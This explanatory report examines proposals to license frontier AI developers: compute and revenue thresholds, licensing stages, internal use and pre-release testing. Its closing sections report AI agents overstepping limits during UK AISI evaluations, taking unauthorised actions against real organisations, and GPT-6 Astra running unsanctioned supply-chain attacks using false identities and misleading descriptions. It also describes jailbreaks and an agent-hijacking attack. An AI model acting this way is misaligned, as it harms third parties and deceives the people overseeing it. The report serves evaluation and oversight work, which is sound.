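# Licensing frontier AI developers: testing, training-data records, security and who sets the standards

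## What is a licence for frontier AI, and who has asked for one?

Under proposals to license frontier AI, a company would legally need permission from a public authority to train or release the most capable AI models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Medicines and aircraft already need this kind of permission before they can be sold. Since 2023, researchers, US senators, campaigners and some frontier developers have proposed licensing systems for AI, which differ most over whether the authority could stop a release.

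### How developers make a frontier model

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides AI development into three stages: setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A developer first buys or rents a cluster of specialised chips, usually thousands of them. It then uses the chips to set up a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. The weights start out random, so at first the model can do nothing useful.

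Pre-training gives the weights their first useful values. The developer collects a huge amount of text and computer code, often with images, and has the model repeatedly predict the next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that this simple objective produces surprisingly broad abilities. The same model can translate, summarise and write software. It can also have abilities that nobody planned or looked for, which is a large part of the case for regulating it.

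After pre-training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones, so developers train it further on feedback. People write sample answers, or compare two of the model's answers and mark the better one, following the developer's written guidance, known as labelling instructions. Developers often use these judgements to train a second model that scores answers automatically, then adjust the main model's weights towards answers with high scores. Some feedback is automated, as when a program checks whether code runs or an AI model grades answers against a list of written principles. The finished model therefore depends on the guidance behind the feedback as well as on the collected data, and a regulator could in principle demand records of both.

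Most developers release a model by offering access through a website or a programming interface, and keep the weights on servers they control. Others publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, so anyone can download and modify them. A developer can change or withdraw a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. It cannot recall stolen weights either, so Smith argues that rules which begin only at deployment come too late, because a rival state could steal the model from a poorly secured cluster during training.

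### What separates a licence from other rules

A licence is an authority's permission to do something that is unlawful without it. The authority can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. With a driving licence, for example, the state tests the applicant, may require glasses at the wheel, and can take the licence away after a serious offence.

The AI proposals also include several instruments weaker than a licence. Registration requires you to tell an authority who you are and what you do, but you don't need its approval. Someone who opens a café in England, for example, must register with the local council, which cannot refuse. Disclosure requires a company to publish information and leaves readers to judge it, as with the nutrition table on a cereal packet. In an audit, an outside examiner checks records and conduct against a set of rules, as accountants do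 with a company's yearly accounts. Certification is a statement by a qualified body that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. It is often voluntary, so a coffee grower, for example, can sell coffee without a Fairtrade mark.

Liability applies only after harm has happened, as when a driver who causes a crash pays for the damage. Smith traces much of the support for licensing to the worry that this is inadequate if the harm from an advanced model could be very severe.

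A scheme's name is not a reliable guide to what it does. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "certifies" types of aircraft, but its certificate is a licence in the sense used here because no manufacturer may sell an aircraft without it. A compulsory government test is not a licence if the developer may release the model whatever the result. It helps to check what happens when the authority objects and when it does nothing.

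American drug law shows how much the second point can matter. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a full approval scheme for AI, recounts the history. In 1937 the firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a compound used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required evidence of safety before a new drug could go on sale, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to deny an application. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and brought in clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety. The AI proposals include similar deadlines, with different consequences when the regulator misses them.

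### The proposals of 2023 to 2025

*Certified Safe* uses the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that show it is safe. The report lists the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and the research organisation RAND (Jason Matheny) among the public supporters of such a regime for frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic would themselves have needed the licence. The report cites documents that the three men gave to Senate committees in 2023. Altman's are written answers that followed a Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May.

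Anderljung and colleagues laid the academic groundwork the same year. The group of 24 came from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed as an author did not commit anyone to every claim in the paper. They give three reasons why frontier models may need their own rules: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. They define a frontier model as any highly capable model that *could* have dangerous capabilities, even if nobody has found them yet, because many precautions have to come before the test results. They concede that this definition is too imprecise for a statute.

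The paper proposes three building blocks: processes for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and means of securing compliance. Licensing is one option for securing compliance. Another is a supervisory authority that can identify and punish breaches without issuing permission in advance. The paper also distinguishes between a deployment licence, which would control release, and a development licence, which would control whether the developer may build the model at all. Later debate often conflates the two. The paper is more tentative about development licences, referring to licensing deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI. The authors worry about both stifling innovation and moving too slowly for the technology.

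In September 2023 two US senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for an AI law that included licensing for advanced models. In 2025 they introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, discussed the 2023 framework in January 2024 and described several forms a licence could take. One licence could cover everything from the start of development, with conditions that the developer must keep meeting. Separate licences could cover data centres, training and deployment. Or the law could require a licence only for deployment but make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. Smith's example of the second option is based on how Microsoft and OpenAI worked together at the time. Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a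 model there and another to offer it to customers.

Whatever form the licence takes, Smith would make it conditional on information security, repeated evaluation of the model, and monitoring after release. He acknowledges that such evaluation relies on a science "very much in its infancy".

*Certified Safe* sets out the most complete procedure of the group, adapted mainly from the FAA's. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold, meaning a set amount of computation, would first need a Training Authorization. This would record details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how its capabilities should progress. Before granting it, the regulator would verify the agreed safety and security measures. During training, which would be monitored, the regulator and developer would draw up a "certification basis", a list of requirements for legal deployment with an experiment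 to demonstrate each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and if the results met the requirements, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating the conditions of lawful use and the developer's continuing duties.

The report supports this approach by citing the safety of American commercial aviation, which it says has had two deaths since 2010 with more than ten million flights a year. One weakness of the comparison, which the report includes among its own five challenges, is that someone must be able to write a specific and comprehensive list of what makes an AI model ready for deployment, then design reliable experiments for each item. Aircraft regulators already have such lists, and the report's urgent recommendations include starting to write one for AI.

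Senator Mitt Romney and four co-sponsors proposed a more modest design in the U.S. Senate on 19 December 2024. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, with authority over models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The office would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it and submit the results with a written notice. The evaluation could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so it excluded a model's tendency to escape human control. The office would also set a baseline for what a person could do without access to a frontier model, and the evaluation would test for danger above it.

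An Under Secretary of Commerce could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and other breaches of the Act carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

By the definition above, the bill would have created a veto, which is not quite a licence. The review was optional, and any waiting period would have had to come from later regulations. It would have been a crime to deploy a model that the office had prohibited, but not one that it had never examined. "Deploy" meant giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a developer could have trained a model and used it internally without facing the veto. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

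The campaign group ControlAI goes much further, proposing three licences in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a training licence for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to present plans for reducing risk and for shutting down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous. Cloud companies and data centres above a certain capacity would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and know their customers. A company that builds a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which would be granted automatically if the product closely resembled an approved one. The regulator would be an independent agency led by commissioners from both parties and possibly funded by industry fees. An expert board could order the shutdown of dangerous models.

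ControlAI also proposes outright bans, which would apply even to models below the thresholds. One would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. No applicant could get a licence for a banned kind of AI, so the scheme is only partly a licensing scheme.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Tests | Training-data records | Security | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Deployment, possibly development | Risk assessments and scrutiny by outside experts | Not among the minimum standards | Not among the minimum standards | A supervisory or licensing authority |
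| Smith | Data centres, training and deployment, together or separately | During training, before release and afterwards | None | Secure facilities, access controls, insider-threat programmes | Commerce, Energy or a new agency |
| *Certified Safe* | Training, then deployment | One or more experiments for each requirement | "Model details" before training | Measures verified before training | A regulator on the FAA's pattern |
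| U.S. Senate bill S. 5616 | Nothing in advance; the office may prohibit deployment | The office's evaluation, run by the developer | Types of training data | Federal cybersecurity standards for weights | An Under Secretary of Commerce |
| ControlAI | Training, large data centres, applications | Risk and shutdown plans; no set test | None | Cyber, physical and insider-threat standards | A new independent commission |

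These schemes cover training data only briefly, and guidance for human labellers even less. Smith's article, the U.S. Senate bill, ControlAI's scheme and the duties that OpenAI and Anthropic proposed for developers in June 2026 include no request for labelling instructions. The Senate bill comes closest. Its evaluation could have covered the types of data behind a model, and its standards for red-teaming (testing in which people try to make the model misbehave) could have extended to how developers select and process data. The Under Secretary could also have demanded any other materials considered necessary for a review. Those could have included labelling instructions, but nothing obliged developers to keep them in a usable form.

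### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and ControlAI stand

OpenAI now proposes a compulsory test without a licence. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June, would require developers to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, for evaluation before public release. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would report on the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy the model, and would publish the findings with its response. If CAISI missed a deadline in the statute, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

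Alongside this test, OpenAI proposes most of the weaker instruments: published safety frameworks, yearly audits by an independent third party, incident reports, and liability for severe harms. Developers would have to protect unreleased weights against outside attackers and their own staff. Organisations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks. The plan's one outright ban applies to customers. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation.

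OpenAI says it withholds the power to refuse because good evaluation needs several sources of expertise, not a single gatekeeper. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that borrows the blueprint's title, grants that there is value in not having one government censor stand between a company and its product. But in her view the result is a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule attached, not really a gate, and the deadline makes it weakest when CAISI is overloaded. She suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. She also notes that holding a company liable after a catastrophe does not undo the harm.

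Khan's criticism of the deadline is persuasive, and OpenAI could change the deadline without giving CAISI a veto. Her evidence supports arguments both for and against the veto. She shows that there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of AI). An authority with full power to refuse a model would also lack such a method, so it would have weak grounds for refusing one over either risk.

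If *Certified Safe* reads Altman's 2023 answers correctly, the blueprint asks for less than OpenAI's chief executive once supported. The company may have changed its position again since. On 10 September 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI wanted "pre-deployment evaluation gates". This would be a real change from June if the gates could block a release, but the term could also describe a required evaluation with no power to block one.

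Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposed that developers publish their safety frameworks and test summaries and certify their own compliance. By June 2026 the company had concluded that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" (*Policy on the AI Exponential*) and that governments should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would see an attempt to lock in the company's dominance.

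Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) offers a range of options and leaves the choice to legislators. Under the main option, developers would publish their own risk assessments and hire at least one independent evaluator to review them. A government agency could step in if a developer had skipped these duties, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if the assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. It could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models, or in extreme cases limits on models already in use. Legislators could also bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, and make it go to court for every remedy.

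Anthropic's plan would let a developer release a model unless somebody stopped it. Khan compares the plan with the FAA, but an aircraft manufacturer has to wait for its certificate. The only licence in the framework is a possible one for evaluators.

A draft bill that Anthropic has since shown to members of Congress is narrower still. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, published on 16 October 2026, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and no other part of government could suspend the model. As of 5 November,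 Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the text as an early private draft, one of several competing proposals before Congress. Another is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would also give the government power to halt dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore ask for less than ControlAI, which proposes that developers need permission before they begin training. The proposals differ most on AI that improves AI. ControlAI would forbid it. OpenAI reports early signs of it in today's systems and would have CAISI develop ways to measure it. Anthropic would make it one of four risks developers must test for.

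## Which developers would need a licence, and at what stage?

A licensing law for frontier AI would apply to very few companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms building such systems at five to ten. The law would still need a rule for identifying them, and the rule would have to work for future models too. It could be based on the computation used to build a model, the model's capabilities, or the size of the company developing it.

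*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. In frontier AI, the danger deserves scrutiny, but computation is much easier to measure.

### Training compute

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is nothing yet to test. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations presents systemic risk, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that EU regulators can also designate smaller models as presenting systemic risk.

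The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill of July 2026, would impose reporting and outside checks on frontier developers and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It returns to the higher line. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the count includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. (Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning is training on scored attempts at a task.)

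A worked example shows why the counting rule matters. Engineers often approximate the compute of a pre-training run as 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and the training algorithm performs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, only those active parameters count. Take a model with 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters, trained on 4 × 10¹³ tokens:

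6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 4% below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the developer then spends 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.06 × 10²⁶ and the Act covers the model. A law that counted only pre-training would not cover it. The extra training is about 9% of the total, which is modest. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that industry observers put training after pre-training at 10 to 20% of the compute budget, and that many expected the share to grow.

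The total also depends on what else the developer has to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including data preparation, abandoned parts of a training run and any "teacher" model whose outputs trained the new one, because a developer could otherwise leave out large parts of its work to stay below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention any of these. For the model in the example, one such item could decide whether the law applies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that companies near a threshold would have reason to exploit the ambiguity. Regulators would then have to audit training practices to establish who was covered.

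Ball and Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that training compute no longer predicts capability as well as it once did. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The model performs better on many tasks when given more computing time to work on an answer, and that computation happens after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Caputo (2025) argues that regulators could follow the hardware and roughly predict the next advance when progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, but that they lose this warning if progress comes from elsewhere.

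### A fixed line in a changing field

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match the model in the example with a ninth of the computation, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model would be as capable and as dangerous as the old one, but it would be far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold and only just above the EU's.

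How soon the equivalent model would drop below the EU's line depends heavily on the assumed rate. At a twofold gain each year, it would take nearly three and a half years, at threefold a little over two, and at fivefold about a year and a half. A regulator that expected a twofold gain and got a fivefold one would change its rule about two years late.

Meanwhile, spending on AI pushes more models over the same compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that any fixed threshold will capture more models each year, and that the yearly increase will grow. A rule based on a fixed threshold would probably cover many ordinary models and miss some dangerous ones.

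The FRONTIER Act addresses only the first of these problems. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but could not lower them. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, but such improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold for dangerous models, which only Congress could do. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds in either direction by secondary legislation, and the AI Act names efficiency gains as a reason to do so.

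### Measured capability

A law could instead define frontier models by what they can do, so that an efficient model would not be exempt just because it used little compute. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act (S. 5061), unveiled in July 2026, does this. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A board based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would design the tests and periodically reassess them.

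Under a capability line, a developer learns whether it needs permission only after it has built and tested the model, so the line cannot decide who needs a licence to begin training unless the regulator relies on forecasts. The words "could be modified" also require a judgement about what other people might later do with the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still dispute which properties are dangerous, and that one purpose of regulation is to gather evidence before the answer is clear.

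A regulator can use compute to select which models to examine, and capability tests to decide which of those need strict conditions. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) starts with a compute threshold and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

### Company size

Thresholds based on revenue or spending exempt small firms and university laboratories from the heaviest rules. The FRONTIER Act has two such tiers, both limited to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A "large" frontier developer had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Both tiers include the revenue and spending of the company's affiliates, so a developer could not avoid a tier by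 splitting itself into subsidiaries.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a model and notify the government of serious incidents. Large developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. Very large developers would also need ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it.

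| Rule | Model threshold | Company threshold | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation | None | Commission can amend |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ operations | None | Regulator can only raise |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Regulator can only raise |
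| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Regulator can only raise |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending a year | Agency reviews yearly |
| Secure AI Act | High performance on dangerous tasks | None | NIST board reassesses tests |

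The figures for Anthropic come from its June framework. Baker Botts uses the same company thresholds to explain the draft bill that Anthropic later showed to Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the draft represents the framework's proposals. The draft therefore probably uses the same thresholds, but lawmakers could change them.

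Joining the tests for a large developer with "and" rather than "or" could exempt a major one. A laboratory that spent $5 billion of its investors' money over three years and sold nothing would fail the FRONTIER Act's revenue test, so it would not count as large, however capable its models were. Anthropic's framework would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research and trained a model above the compute line. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) describes another House draft, from June, aimed at developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A test based on revenue alone would also exclude this laboratory.

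### The stages at which a licence could apply

Control could begin with the hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme, which would discourage secret or poorly secured training runs. Large clusters of chips are also easier to find than software. But regulators would learn little from a chip permit about the model a developer will train, and as methods improve, a company can do more with chips it already owns.

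A licence to start training would let the regulator check security before there are any valuable weights to steal. Smith gives theft of weights as an example of a risk that rules on deployment alone may miss. But the regulator would have to decide from plans and forecasts, and dangerous abilities can appear without warning. It would also need a rule for models that become frontier models after their original training run. The model in the compute example crosses 10²⁶ only during reinforcement learning, perhaps months later, so a licence requirement tied to the original run would never apply to it.

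At release, the regulator has a finished model to test. A licence required at this stage could prevent the public from misusing a dangerous model, but it would not prevent theft during training or harm from the developer's own use. Publishing the weights may need separate permission, because it is irreversible. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report but no approval.

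A model can also change after release, for example if its developer adds tools, lets customers fine-tune it or relaxes its safeguards. Requiring a licence for every update would delay routine repairs, but requiring one for too few would let a developer get approval for a less capable version and upgrade it afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications. Anthropic's framework would require new documentation when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The safeguards test is useful because relaxing safeguards can make a model more dangerous to the public without any change to its weights.

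A licence held by the developer would still not cover changes that other companies make. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that powerful AI systems often combine several models with additional software, called scaffolding, and that much of the systems' capability and risk comes from the combination.

### Internal use before release

A developer can use a model internally long before releasing it to customers, for example to write software, run experiments or help build the next model. A licence required only for release would leave this use outside the regulator's control, even though the model could already damage the company's systems, help an insider steal secrets or escape onto outside networks.

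If the law required permission before internal use, it would be hard to define when that use begins, because developers have to run a model throughout training to find out whether it is safe. The law would therefore need an exemption for testing. But a test in which the model writes code and operates real computers can carry the same risks as ordinary work, and a developer could describe months of productive use as an evaluation. A workable rule might instead depend on whether the model can reach the internet, change important code or act without a person checking each step.

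Internal use is also harder to observe than a public launch. The U.S. House of Representatives bill relies mainly on reports. Large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. They would also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally. For very large developers, the IVO's assessments would cover internal use too. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend internal use in an emergency, but developers would not need approval to begin it.

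Three months is a long time if the developer is already using the model to help build its successor. Anthropic would require developers to publish risk reports every six months, covering internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones they offer to customers, with more frequent reports if AI progress speeds up. Under either schedule, the government could learn of a dangerous use well after it began, unless the developer had to report it sooner as an incident.

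### Licensing the company

A bank needs a licence to operate, but not a new one for each loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules for frontier AI should likewise apply mainly to the company, and they suggest yearly spending on AI research or compute as one possible trigger. They discuss which companies to cover and do not endorse a licence, but a legislature could use the same trigger to require one.

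Company-level rules would suit internal use particularly well. A regulator could examine how the developer controls access to its models, protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by staff, without first deciding which version of a model needs a permit. The rules would still cover a developer that moved from large pre-training runs to another method. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking and insurance regulators already use this approach because the products they oversee change quickly.

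The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers apply to companies, but a company enters them only by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A very large developer that had trained such a model would still be a frontier developer if all its new models fell below that threshold, but the Secretary's emergency power would not cover the new models.

A spending threshold could miss a small team that builds a dangerous model cheaply, particularly if the team starts from weights that someone else has published. It could also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. A company licence shows only that the developer is fit to do the work, not that a particular model is safe to release, and withdrawing it could shut down harmless products along with the dangerous one. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules should still apply to individual models. A licensing law could make the same division,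 with a company licence covering security and internal use, and separate approval for the few models whose test results raise concern.

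## What would have to be tested before a model is released?

A regulator that approves models one at a time has to decide which harms to test for and how bad a result can be before it refuses approval. Developers and government institutes already run many of the tests it would need, but there is much less agreement on what should count as a pass. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. It measured how often the model launched attacks that nobody had asked for, but did not declare a pass or a fail.

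### Choosing the harms and the thresholds

A licensing test would probably cover at least biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and cannot be stopped. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, the same figures as in Anthropic's draft bill. The model must also contribute by giving help with a weapon beyond what is publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

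Testing has to identify dangerous models before they cause a billion dollars of damage, so each harm needs a threshold based on what the model can do. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cyber level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

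For biological weapons, a threshold can be based on the difference between what people achieve with and without the model, as under the Romney bill's proposed baseline. A tester might give beginners a harmless laboratory task, let half use the model and the rest only the internet, and set the threshold at a certain difference between the two groups' success rates.

Loss of control is harder to express this way because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. UK AISI has published tests of whether models can copy themselves to other computers or break out of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which testers run them. A model that can do neither is less worrying, but these tests don't measure whether a capable model would try, so the regulator also needs a test of behaviour.

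### Testing the model with its safeguards off

Besides training models to refuse dangerous requests, many developers add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block misuse. Testers first remove as many of these safeguards as they can, to find out what someone could do with the model after bypassing them or stealing the weights. They also have to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation), because poor instructions or a short time limit can make a dangerous model look harmless.

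The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires elicitation from developers that sign it. Signing is voluntary and is a way to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers that sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers. Their elicitation must also match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model and the way they expect customers to use it. Elicitation can mean giving the model more computing time, better tools and software, or further training on the task.

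A cyber test that UK AISI published on 1 December 2026 shows why the effort matters. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with encrypted internal traffic, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and no planted weakness. The models started on a computer connected to the network but had no login details for it, and they had to work out for themselves how to take control of the research department's Windows systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped each run after a day would have missed at least half of its successes.

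The result comes close to meeting OpenAI's condition about attacking well-defended targets when given a general goal, but an assessor could argue either way about whether it does. Zero Energy had no security staff to respond to an attack, and UK AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into.

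A different test might show a different limit to what a model can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on attacks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Astra did substantially better than Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite". A legal threshold would therefore have to specify the test and the difficulty level, or each side could choose the result it preferred.

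### Attacking the safeguards

The testers then turn the safeguards back on and try to defeat them. They need to record how much skill, time and money this takes, since a filter that stops a casual user may not stop an expert.

In July 2025, CAISI looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two vulnerabilities and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. A shorter review could have ended with that conclusion. After further analysis, the team combined the vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking AI agents. The combined attack got past the product's protections about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites.

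Safeguard tests also go out of date. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It said the technique worked against the best-defended systems. An unchanged model that passed in January might have failed in March.

For a model with published weights, the test results with safeguards off matter most, because users can run it without the developer's classifiers. The developer can instead reduce the risk by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that it worked, but that the effect might not last if somebody trains the model further.

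### Testing behaviour: UK AISI and GPT-6 Astra

Testers also need to know what a model does when it works for hours without supervision. In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that models attempting a cybersecurity challenge in one of its own evaluations had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The instructions listed the networks that the models could attack and several systems that they could not, but according to OpenAI, the models had live internet access and no explicit rules for using it.

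UK AISI then built a test of the same behaviour in which no real person could be harmed. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, written by an AI model, in which an agent is stuck on a difficult cybersecurity challenge and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The agent usually starts from a summary of its earlier work, like the summaries long-running agents use when they run out of room for the full record. In one scenario, the summary lists 21 numbered attempts and checks over more than 19 hours, without success.

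A second model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the computers, websites and people, so Astra's commands had no effect outside the simulation. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. They could read Astra's full reasoning.

They were looking for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Nobody had suggested such an attack, but in a typical case Astra linked part of the target's system to a real open-source program and wrote malicious code for it. It then opened an account under a false identity and asked the program's maintainer to accept the code, often with a misleading description.

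Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra at least tried to deliver the malicious code in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. The rates might have been higher with more time, because some runs ended while a model was still trying to solve a simulated CAPTCHA.

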